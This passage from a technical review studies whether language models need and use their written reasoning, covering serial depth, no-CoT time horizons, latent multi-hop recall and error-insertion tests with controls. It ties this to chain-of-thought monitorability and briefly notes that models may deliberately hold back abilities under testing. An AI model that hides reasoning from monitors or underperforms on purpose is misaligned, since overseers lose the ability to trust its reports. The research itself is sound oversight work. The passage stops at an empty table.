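Only these points interrupt the count, and the result is called NLS depth. A model that reasons in newly invented tokens therefore has high NLS depth, even if it writes them one at a time. Reinforcement learning doesn't change NLS depth, even if the trace turns into gibberish. This makes the measure easy to apply, but a low value doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the trace.

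Sheffield and colleagues also changed the gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several of the older operations. A circuit may have at most $10^{26}$ of them. For Gemma 3's smallest model, the bound falls from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same in both cases, so depths are comparable only if they use the same gates. For an ordinary transformer, the new count is roughly

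$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

where $S$ is the context length. With 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768, this gives 1,976, close to the detailed calculation.

No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have, depth will double only every three to four years. Switching to latent reasoning could increase depth by a much larger factor at once.

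### How long a task can a model do in its head?

Behavioural measurements test the model's performance without analysing the circuit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. A no-CoT time horizon is the same measure for answers given without written reasoning. A 50% horizon of three minutes means that the model correctly answers about half of the problems that take people three minutes.

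Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on easy mathematics, and found that the figure had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself, with reasoning on, estimated how long a typical AIME participant would need, so the horizon is not based on timing people.

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues extended the method to a broad set of benchmarks and estimated GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon at 3.0 minutes. They expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) put its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes. Growing from 3 minutes to that range takes 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, or about 21 to 34 months of progress at Greenblatt's rate.

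The estimate for Astra is much less certain than it looks, because the tests were too easy. The method fits a curve for the success rate $p$ on tasks that take people time $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

$h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls off. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and fitting the curve to the 31 with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with an interval that had almost no upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to an hour. Other plausible choices for the imaginary benchmarks gave medians between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours.

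With $h = 18.7$ minutes and the fitted $k$ of 0.554, Astra reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a human about a minute and a half or less. So even if the 18.7-minute figure is right, Astra can't reliably do twenty minutes' worth of human work without writing out its reasoning.

The accuracies on individual benchmarks don't depend on imaginary data, and they are better evidence that something changed:

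| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra also had a different prompt, which told it to give the answer as its first token, and this may account for a little of the gain. Progress was very uneven. On KenKen, Astra's 50% horizon was about 15 seconds.

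Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest that Astra loops its layers, and its depth could be two or three times that of its immediate predecessors. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is unclear, and extra depth is only one possibility. Knowing that Astra's depth was at most twice GPT-4's would not have let anyone predict a jump from 1% to 55%.

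### Chains of facts

Human minutes are a poor measure of serial steps, because people do one thing at a time and a model can do many at once. The number of facts a question chains together is a better measure. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state that joined the union in the position given by Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's state flower is goldenrod.

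A correct answer doesn't prove that the model worked out the middle step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without working out the year, because it has often seen her name near "United States" or because it guesses a common host. The researchers therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

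Using invented facts rules out this kind of memory. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Their success is firm evidence of latent reasoning, because nobody had written down the combined fact. Their failure may reflect how models store facts from brief extra training more than their ability to chain steps.

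Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, went back to real facts, choosing unrelated ones so that always giving the commonest answer would score below 5%. The results for three models were:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro are their scores with filler, which helped both models. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, although it is newer.

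Accuracy can fall sharply when a question adds one more dependent step. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked for the sum of two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death, but 7.3% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. Both models could recall two facts in parallel and add them, but often failed when they had to use the total to look up another fact.

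Models seem to struggle mostly with recalling facts late in the forward pass. Greenblatt also put the facts into the prompt as tables, so that each hop only required finding a matching entry. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 did two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. Astra made no errors on a similar lookup task with up to ten hops. Accuracy also depends on how well a model knows the facts. When Greenblatt used better-known ones, Opus 4's accuracy on two hops rose from 31% to 52%. The number of hops a model can do without writing them down therefore depends on the kind of step involved, and a single figure would be misleading.

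### Accuracy with a trace minus accuracy without one

For most tasks nobody knows the shortest chain of steps, so researchers estimate necessity by subtraction:

$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{CoT}} - a_{\text{no-CoT}}$$

Opus 4.5 averaged 90.6% on Greenblatt's competition problems with a written reasoning trace and 45.2% without one, a gap of 45.4 points. The share of problems it solved only with a trace is therefore at least 45.4%, and at most the 54.8% it failed without one. Identifying those problems requires repeated attempts at each one in both conditions.

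Memorised answers make the gap between accuracy with and without written reasoning too small. A model that saw a competition problem in training may answer immediately from memory, so written reasoning will look unnecessary, even though the model could still need it for a new problem of the same kind.

The answer format can distort the gap in either direction. A long answer gives the model room to reason, as in the erasure experiments, so the tests of Astra separated short answers from longer ones. Models with tools can also reason in the comments of the code they run. A strict format, however, may make a model fail a question it could otherwise answer. Guessing raises no-CoT accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so an experimenter should subtract the chance rate before comparing tasks.

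Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so to get immediate answers, Greenblatt wrote the start of its answers for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. This may understate what the model can do. There is also a small chance that the result overstates it, because the model may have reasoned and the service that passed on its answers may have left the reasoning out.

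Even a model that complies may perform below its ability. With no worked examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of the two-fact sums right, and 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Testing only the first prompt would have overestimated the gap by 20 points. Sheffield and colleagues see no standard way to avoid this problem, because light prompting may miss abilities that the model has or is deliberately holding back, while heavy fine-tuning may teach it new ones.

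A small gap can also mean that the model usually fails either way. If it solves 5% of a set of puzzles with a trace and 3% without, the gap is 2 points, but the puzzles may still require many sequential steps.

Measurements of the gap between accuracy with and without CoT also go out of date. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5's no-CoT accuracy was 39%, so the gap could be at most 61 points. Astra's was 77%, which limits the gap to 23 points, and adding 500 counting tokens as filler raised its accuracy by another 12 points. Astra has no gap on the chains of lookups. An experimenter who inserts errors into traces on these tasks has to measure no-CoT accuracy again for each new model.

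## When an inserted error can tell us anything

Low no-CoT accuracy is evidence that a model needs its trace. Researchers insert errors to test whether the model also uses what it has written. Nwadike and colleagues state the usual rule that a model relying on its written steps should change its answer predictably when an experimenter alters a step that matters to the solution. If the answer hardly ever changes, the trace reveals little about how the model reached it.

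Whether the rule holds depends on what the experimenter does with the rest of the trace. We can work out most of this by analyzing a small example, without taking measurements. The example shows which results the test could produce in principle, but not how often real models produce them.

### One wrong line and three ways to go on

Five objects start in the order ABCDE, and the question lists five instructions for rearranging them. "Rotate 1–3" means that the object in position 1 moves to position 3 and the other two move up. The model writes down the arrangement after each instruction. An experimenter then changes line 3 from CBDAE to BDCAE, and can do one of three things with the later lines:

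- Keep the rest. Lines 4 and 5 stay as they were, and the model must answer at once.
- Cut and continue. The experimenter deletes lines 4 and 5, and the model writes on from the wrong line.
- Rewrite the rest. The experimenter recomputes lines 4 and 5 from the wrong line, and the model must answer at once.

| Line | Instruction | Correct trace | Keep the rest | Cut and continue | Rewrite the rest |
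|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotate 1–3 | BCADE | BCADE | BCADE | BCADE |
| 2 | Rotate 3–5 | BCDEA | BCDEA | BCDEA | BCDEA |
| 3 | Swap 1 and 2, swap 4 and 5 | CBDAE | BDCAE | BDCAE | BDCAE |
| 4 | Rotate 2–4 | CDABE | CDABE | (model writes) | BCADE |
| 5 | Rotate 1–3 | DACBE | DACBE | (model writes) | CABDE |

All five instructions are even permutations, so this is a short version of the A5 task, which is maximally serial on long random lists if TC0 and NC1 differ. Many models could follow five instructions without writing anything, so the argument is about the same kind of trace with 1,000 lines.

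The choice of error matters too. BDCAE is an even rearrangement of ABCDE, like every arrangement that these instructions can produce. If the experimenter had swapped just two letters of line 3, the result would have been an odd rearrangement, which a model could have rejected as impossible without comparing it with any other line.

### Keeping the later steps

If the later lines are left in place, the last one still gives the right answer, DACBE, and the model only has to copy it. A model that can't compose the list without writing will do this as easily as one that worked everything out in its activations, so an unchanged answer doesn't distinguish between them. Deleting the last line hardly helps, because line 4 is only one instruction away from the answer.

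Lanham and colleagues saw this problem in a related test of reworded traces. The final steps almost always contained the model's answer, so rewording the whole trace would trivially have led to the same answer. So they reworded only the beginning and had the model regenerate the rest.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, made it possible to compare the treatments on the same models. They replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain and measured the fall in the log-probability of the original answer. In one variant they kept the later steps, in another the model wrote them afresh, and in a third they removed the step and everything after it. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

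| Model | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Fall, later steps kept | Fall, later steps rewritten by the model | Fall, step and later steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 2.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 50% | 1.10 | 1.16 | 3.95 |

A fall of 0.43 makes the original answer about 1.5 times less likely, and a fall of 3.47 makes it about 32 times less likely. Qwen3-8B depended on having a trace, since its accuracy without one was 17%. Yet replacing a single step made little difference as long as the model could still read the later steps. Anyone who ran only that variant could have wrongly concluded that the model made little use of the trace.

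Keeping the later steps sometimes gives the larger effect. On SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the fall for Mistral-7B was 2.05 with the later steps kept and 1.04 when the model rewrote them. This is probably because simpler problems have shorter traces, so the replaced step is more often the one that contains the answer, and a model that continues writing after that step can restore the answer.

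The choice of edit matters just as much. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) edited the traces of four Qwen3 models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The models still had access to the evidence when they answered. Deleting a step turned 5% to 11% of the correct answers wrong, while replacing the answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph turned 40% to 58% wrong. These models evidently took the answer from the trace much of the time, but this doesn't show whether the earlier steps affected that answer.

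### Cutting the trace after the error

Cutting removes the stated answer. Lanham and colleagues used this form in their original test, and Jia and Mu use it too. If the model recovers the right answer, Jia and Mu conclude that the written reasoning did not causally determine the output.

On the permutation task, a model can recover and still have needed its trace completely. The text now ends with the wrong line 3, and the model has to write line 4:

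1. To follow the error, it reads BDCAE, applies instruction 4 and writes BCADE.
2. To recover, it reads BCDEA from line 2, applies instructions 3 and 4 in the same pass, and writes CDABE.

To recover from the error, the model has to carry out one extra instruction. The question still contains instruction 3 and line 2 is still correct, so the model can apply instructions 3 and 4 to line 2 to get line 4. It can then continue from line 4 as usual, without using line 3. The same is true of an error in line 500 of 1,000. A model with a latent reach of two instructions could recover from it, even though it could not come close to doing the whole list without writing.

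So recovery is possible even on a maximally serial task. The Necessity theorem does not rule this out, because it covers models that must answer immediately, and here the model writes a new trace after the cut that carries all the remaining serial work. The recovery shows that the answer did not depend on the wrong version of line 3, but not that it was independent of the trace.

Jia and Mu prefer forced continuation to asking for the answer in a separate turn, because a new turn would let the model solve the problem again from the question. But during a forced continuation, the model also has the question in its input and room to write, so it could ignore the damaged trace and start again at line 1. Limiting the continuation's length would prevent a complete restart, but the model could still repair one line.

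An experimenter could instead cut the trace and require an immediate answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, corrupts one step and removes those that follow. If the model must then answer immediately, it has to do all the remaining steps in its activations, and it may fail because the written steps are missing rather than because of the error. Cutting the trace at the same point but leaving the step correct would separate the two causes.

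### A necessary step and a necessary trace

The word "necessary" has two meanings in this literature, and the permutation task separates them.

One meaning is causal and applies to a step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt a definition by Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference. Suppose the model answered correctly, so that its answer $A$ equals the right answer $y$. Replace one step with a corrupted version and generate the steps after it again, which gives a new answer $A'$. The probability that the step was necessary is

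$$\mathrm{PN} = P(A' \neq y \mid A = y)$$

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) applies the word to the whole trace, and calls it necessary if perturbing it changes the answer.

The other meaning, serial necessity, is computational and depends on what the model could do without the text.

A trace can be computationally necessary even if no step in it is causally necessary. If a model can repair any one line of the permutation trace, PN is zero for every line, yet erasing all the lines reduces accuracy to 1/60. The model can do without any one line only because the others are intact. Conversely, if a model follows the planted 7 in the apple problem and answers 12, the step was causally necessary on that occasion, even if the model could have added 5 and 3 without writing anything.

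Yu and colleagues use their measure to shorten traces, and the causal sense is the right one for that purpose. On GSM8K, removing low-scoring steps cut Qwen-2.5-72B's traces from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0–2.3, while accuracy rose from 90% to 96–97%. Most steps could therefore be removed without lowering accuracy, but this does not show whether the model could have managed with no steps.

The score also depends on what the new continuation is allowed to contain. Yu and colleagues require the replacement and everything after it to differ in meaning from the original text. In the permutation task, a repaired continuation is identical to the original lines 4 and 5, so this requirement would exclude it. A line that scores zero when the model can continue freely would then score one. In one of their variants, a separate, stronger model writes the continuations, so the score partly reflects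 what that model can do without the step.

### Rewriting the later steps to match

Rewriting the rest of the trace removes the easy ways to recover from the error, because the trace now ends with CABDE, the wrong answer, and the model has no room to write a correction. But in a group, the model can still give the right answer without composing the whole list internally.

Let $g_k$ be instruction $k$ and $s_k$ the true arrangement after it, so that $s_k = s_{k-1}\,g_k$. The experimenter replaces $s_k$ with $s'_k$ and recomputes everything after it. Both versions apply the same later instructions:

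$$s_n = s_k\,(g_{k+1}\cdots g_n), \qquad s'_n = s'_k\,(g_{k+1}\cdots g_n)$$

Every element of a group has an inverse, so we can solve the second equation for the product in brackets, which is $(s'_k)^{-1}s'_n$, and put the result into the first:

$$s_n = s_k\,(s'_k)^{-1}\,s'_n$$

The corrupted trace contains $s'_k$ and $s'_n$. It also contains the correct $s_{k-1}$, from which one more instruction gives $s_k$. The long product of later instructions no longer has to be computed, because the experimenter did that serial work when rewriting the trace and the result is implicit in $s'_k$ and $s'_n$.

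With letters, the calculation amounts to a substitution. Compare the wrong line 3 with the right one:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong line 3 | B | D | C | A | E |
| Right line 3 | C | B | D | A | E |

So B should be C, D should be B, and C should be D. Making these replacements in the wrong last line, CABDE, gives the right answer, DACBE. Sums are even simpler to correct. If the running total was 4 too high at some point and every later line is consistent with it, subtracting 4 from the final total gives the right answer.

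Finding the error does not require serial work either. He and colleagues point out that a shallow circuit can check all the lines in parallel, since each check involves only one line, the line before it and one instruction. If there is a single error, one check fails and shows where it is. Locating the error, computing $s_k$ and making the substitution all take a fixed number of operations, however long the list is. A shallow computation can therefore get the right answer from the corrupted trace, although not from the question alone.

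The derivation shows only that recovery is possible. It gives no evidence that a language model has learned the method, and ordinary training does little to encourage learning it. But because recovery is possible, a correct answer after a consistent rewrite would not prove that the model composed the list internally.

More errors make the correction harder. Write $c_k$ for line $k$ as it stands in the trace, let $c_0$ be the starting order, and let $e_k = (c_{k-1}g_k)\,c_k^{-1}$. This is the identity wherever a line follows correctly from the one before. Then

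$$s_n = e_1 e_2 \cdots e_n\,c_n$$

With three errors, only three factors matter, but if every line had an independent random error, the model would have to multiply $n$ random group elements, which is the original problem. The trace would then be no more useful than random tokens, so corrupting every line has the same effect as erasing the trace.

The derivation's steps must also be reversible. In iterated squaring, an error that changes an intermediate result to 1 makes every later result 1. The rewritten lines then contain no information about the correct later results, so the model would have to do the remaining squarings itself.

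Even with consistent rewriting, a model may give CABDE simply because it is the last thing in the trace, without using lines 3 or 4. It could even have worked out DACBE in its activations and given the written answer instead. Rewriting only the last line would be a useful comparison. If that changes the answer as often as rewriting lines 3 to 5 does, the test has detected copying.

Such rewrites are also hard to produce for ordinary text. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) used a pattern-matching program to change a value in one equation of a GSM8K trace and carry the change through to a wrong final answer. The program failed when a trace skipped or only implied steps, because the results did not reappear in later equations. One error changed 12 students to 10.41722 students. A model could reject a fractional number of students without checking the calculation,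 so a recovery would reveal little about its arithmetic. Jia and Mu corrupted only one step at a time and left consistent errors over several steps to future work.

The two transformers that He and colleagues built by hand show how much the outcome depends on the way a model reads its trace. Both write the running products followed by many copies of the answer. One gives the most frequent element in the trace as its answer. The other checks every line and gives a fixed answer if any check fails. He and colleagues used them to study shuffling, but their responses to an inserted error follow from the construction:

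| | Most frequent element | Checks every line |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rest | Right answer | Fixed answer |
| Rewrite the rest | The answer the error implies | Fixed answer |
| Erase the trace | Falls to 1/60 on long lists | Falls to 1/60 on long lists |

Both models need their traces equally. But if an experimenter inserted an error, kept the rest of the trace, and recorded only whether the answer changed, the checking model alone would appear to rely on its trace, even though it never follows an error.

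### Following an error in a trace that was not needed

A model may follow a false statement about something it could have worked out unaided, so propagation does not prove that the model needed the trace. Language models learn to continue text in a way that fits what comes before. Lanham and colleagues suggest that models with only this training may depend more on text they have generated than models further trained on human judgments of quality do. If so, two models could be equally able to answer without a trace and still differ in how often they follow an error.

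The wording of the error can produce the same effect. One of Jia and Mu's edits, which they call confidence injection, asserts a wrong answer with false certainty. When they inserted assertive statements of this general kind into GSM8K traces, Llama-3.1-8B treated the statement as the final answer and wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases. Jia and Mu count these cases as propagation, since the accepted answer was wrong, but describe them as deference and leave them out of their main results. The model did no reasoning after the error, so these cases can't show that it needed to reason in writing.

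Training can also directly increase a model's sensitivity to its trace. Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned models on continuations in which an irrelevant step had disrupted the reasoning. They tested Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 72% without a trace and 77% with one, so it barely needed the trace. Replacing a step lowered the log-probability of its answer by an average of 0.07 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after.

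The questions and the architecture were the same before and after the fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned to let its steps influence its answer, which was the aim of the training. Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy without a trace only before the fine-tuning, so the model's need for the trace may have changed, but the change would have to be large to explain a tenfold increase.

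### How much one result should change our minds

A result is informative to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Take two explanations of how the model reached its answer: it computed the answer from the trace, or it computed the answer without it. For any outcome $o$ of the test, the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LR}(o) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{computed from the trace})}{P(o \mid \text{computed without the trace})}$$

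We multiply the odds we gave the first explanation before the test by this ratio to get its odds after the test. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, even if the outcome looks striking.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines pure forms of both explanations for a question with one reasoning step. In perfect step-by-step reasoning, the solution depends only on the written step, while in perfect skip-step reasoning, it depends only on the question. A single inserted error would show which one was true if these were the only possibilities, but most real tasks allow mixtures. Each line of a permutation trace depends on the line before it and on an instruction in the question, so a model that works from its trace has to use both and can detect when they disagree.

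The following numbers are invented. In the uninformative case, the experimenter cuts the trace after the error and lets the model continue. A model that works from its trace usually makes the one-line repair, and a model that doesn't sometimes defers to the error anyway:

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Computed from the trace | Computed without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the error implies | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
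| Right answer | 75% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Some other answer | 10% | 10% | 1 |

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that the answer came from the trace. Propagation raises it to 60% and recovery lowers it to 48%, so neither result should change many people's minds.

In the informative case, the experimenter rewrites the later steps and forces an immediate answer. Separate tests have shown that this model seldom corrects a consistent trace and seldom defers to a false one when it can do the task unaided:

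| Outcome (invented numbers) | Computed from the trace | Computed without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the error implies | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Right answer | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |
| Some other answer | 10% | 6% | 1.7 |

If we start from even odds, propagation now raises the probability to 95%, and recovery lowers it to 10%. Only the probabilities of these outcomes under the two explanations have changed. To estimate those probabilities, we need to know how the model repairs errors and how readily it defers, and we can't learn this from a single corruption test.

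The starting odds also matter, and no-CoT accuracy is the best guide to them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves every list with its trace and 2% of them without it. The trace must have contributed to the answer for at least 98% of the lists, so the odds that it contributed start at 49 to 1. A recovery with a ratio of 0.94 lowers them to about 46 to 1, still a 98% probability. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the recovery that the trace was decorative.

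So when a model nearly always fails a task without its trace, an inserted error can add little to what erasing the trace has already shown about whether the model needs it. The error mainly tests whether the model checks its work. An inserted error is more useful when no-CoT accuracy is high, because it can reveal whether the model uses a trace it could do without. Even a ratio of 20 is evidence only that the model uses its trace. The model might still have been able to reach the same answer another way.

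### Controls

A corruption test needs five controls before its result can bear on either need or use:

- **No-CoT accuracy.** The experimenter should measure it on the same questions and with the same model, and record it question by question. An average of 50% could mean that the model needs its trace for half the questions and not for the others, and the errors might spread only in the first half.
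- **Filler.** This condition shows whether the model needs the content of the trace or only the extra positions.
- **An uncorrupted continuation.** The experimenter cuts the trace at the same place, leaves the correct step in, and treats the rest as in the corrupted version. Lanham and colleagues sampled their traces with some randomness, so a second continuation could have ended in a different answer without any error. If 12% of uncorrupted continuations end wrongly and 40% of corrupted ones do (invented figures), the error accounts for 28 points. When the model always picks its most likely token, an uncorrupted continuation simply reproduces the original, and a harmless paraphrase is a better control. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* used one that had to preserve every name and number. Deleting a step turned 11.1% of the smallest model's correct answers wrong, but the effect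 was only 8.0 points after subtracting that of the paraphrase. For the largest model, just 118 of 1,014 questions had a paraphrase that met the requirement, so its corrected figure is much less certain.
- **Consistent later steps.** If the experimenter keeps any steps after the error, they have to follow from it, including the line that states the answer. A version with only the last line changed helps to detect copying.
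- **Scoring the implied answer.** The experimenter should work out in advance which answer the error leads to, and count that answer separately from the right one and from all others. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) uses these three categories in a study of students' errors, where it has a model continue a student's flawed reasoning. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the inserted error leads to 6%, which is not among the choices, and the model picks a different wrong option, 4.67%. They scored only whether the answer changed. In the HotpotQA experiment, between 40% and 58% of answers became wrong after the swap, but only 28% to 39% were the inserted title. The error should also lead to a different answer from the original. In a group it always does, because $s'_n$ can equal $s_n$ only if $s'_k$ equals $s_k$. If a question asks whether a total of 250 is more than 100, changing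 an 8 to a 12 along the way leaves the answer at "yes", and a model that followed the error all the way would look as if it had recovered.

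## How often inserted errors spread on ordinary benchmarks

On standard benchmarks, between a few per cent and well over half of inserted errors lead to a wrong answer. The rates tend to be higher on tasks that are hard for the model, but the published numbers don't show that these are the tasks for which it needs its trace.

### The first measurements

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each. In the early-answering test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In the adding-mistakes test, a second model rewrote one sentence to add a mistake, and the first model continued from there and answered. At least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake.

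The score is the area above a curve that plots how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the cut or mistake. A score of 0.52 means the answer changed about half the time, averaged over positions.

| Task | Score, trace cut | Score, mistake added | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
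| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA has the second-highest scores, although writing a trace raised accuracy on it by only one point. On HellaSwag, writing a trace lowered accuracy, yet inserted mistakes changed the model's answers more often than on five other tasks. Lanham and colleagues were surprised by how weakly the scores were related to how much the trace improved accuracy.

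In the table, the mistake score is much more strongly related to accuracy than to the gain in accuracy from a trace. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The mistake score's rank correlation with the gain is about 0.3. Its rank correlation with accuracy without a trace is about −0.9, and the figure is nearly the same for accuracy when the model writes a trace. So the mistake score mostly follows how good the model is at the task, and better models tend to have lower scores.

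Some of that may be noise, because the scores include changes that random sampling would cause even without an inserted mistake. Such changes are probably common where the model is right only 43% of the time.

Lanham and colleagues also reported that larger models produced less faithful reasoning. To save computation, they tested this by counting how often a model gave the same answer with and without a trace, instead of inserting mistakes. The two methods had ranked the tasks in much the same way. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one.

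Later work changed this result the most. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and at first found similar trends. But small models often favour one answer letter whatever the question is, and this bias alone can make them give the same answer twice. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the measure by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the choices.

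Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the corrected measure, up from 2.5% before the correction. A model that is right both with and without a trace gives the same answer twice, so a very capable model will look unfaithful almost by definition. Bentham and colleagues did not repeat the mistake insertion, so their finding does not affect the differences between tasks in the table.

### Seven kinds of error

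Jia and Mu tested seven kinds of error, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They used GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which earlier language models did badly. They kept the 7,691 of 11,390 questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps.

They then changed one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace, deleted what followed and had the model continue. This gave 21,238 labelled continuations. The table shows how often each kind of error led to a wrong answer:

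| Kind of error | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a number | 8.6% | – | – |
| Swapping an operator, such as + for − | 2.6% | – | – |
| Asserting a wrong answer with false certainty | – | 31.0% | 43.8% |
| Ruling out the right answer | – | 26.4% | 43.4% |
| Reversing a conclusion | – | 24.5% | 43.5% |
| Adding a misleading analogy | – | 20.5% | 41.3% |
| Denying a factual claim | – | 8.5% | 32.4% |
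| All errors | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |

Inserted errors spread more on benchmarks where Gemma was less accurate. Its accuracy with a trace was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu describe this pattern as a transition from "decorative" to "load-bearing" reasoning.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. GSM8K was both the easiest of the three benchmarks and the only one with numerical errors. They therefore ran the missing combinations. For GSM8K, they rewrote the five text errors so that each asserted a wrong number. For a harder task, they inserted numerical errors into multistep arithmetic, a part of BIG-Bench Hard in which the model evaluates long expressions with brackets.

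| | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text errors | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors spread 16 times as often on multistep arithmetic as on GSM8K, partly because about four-fifths of the numerical errors on GSM8K were swapped operators, which rarely spread. When Jia and Mu compared errors by size, their default change to a number spread 8.6% of the time on GSM8K and 64.5% of the time on multistep arithmetic, or 7.5 times as often.

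Adding 1 to a number gave rates of 6.1% and 68.1% on the two tasks, and doubling it gave 5.9% and 66.4%, so Gemma was no better at recovering from an obviously wrong number than from a slightly wrong one.

Text errors follow a different pattern. On multistep arithmetic they spread 18.6% of the time, less often than on MMLU as a whole. On two other computational tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, numerical errors spread slightly less often than text errors. Jia and Mu think numerical errors do damage only when the task is arithmetic, because they are irrelevant to other tasks.

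Jia and Mu checked whether the model had taken up the error by measuring what share of the words and numbers found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. On GSM8K, the share was 38% when the final answer was wrong and 27% when the model silently recovered. The corresponding shares were 3.8% and 1.9% on MMLU, and 1.7% and 0.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The differences are in the expected direction, but outside arithmetic the overlap is so small that it is weak evidence about any single case.

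### Two more models, and nine others

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Accuracy with a trace is in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
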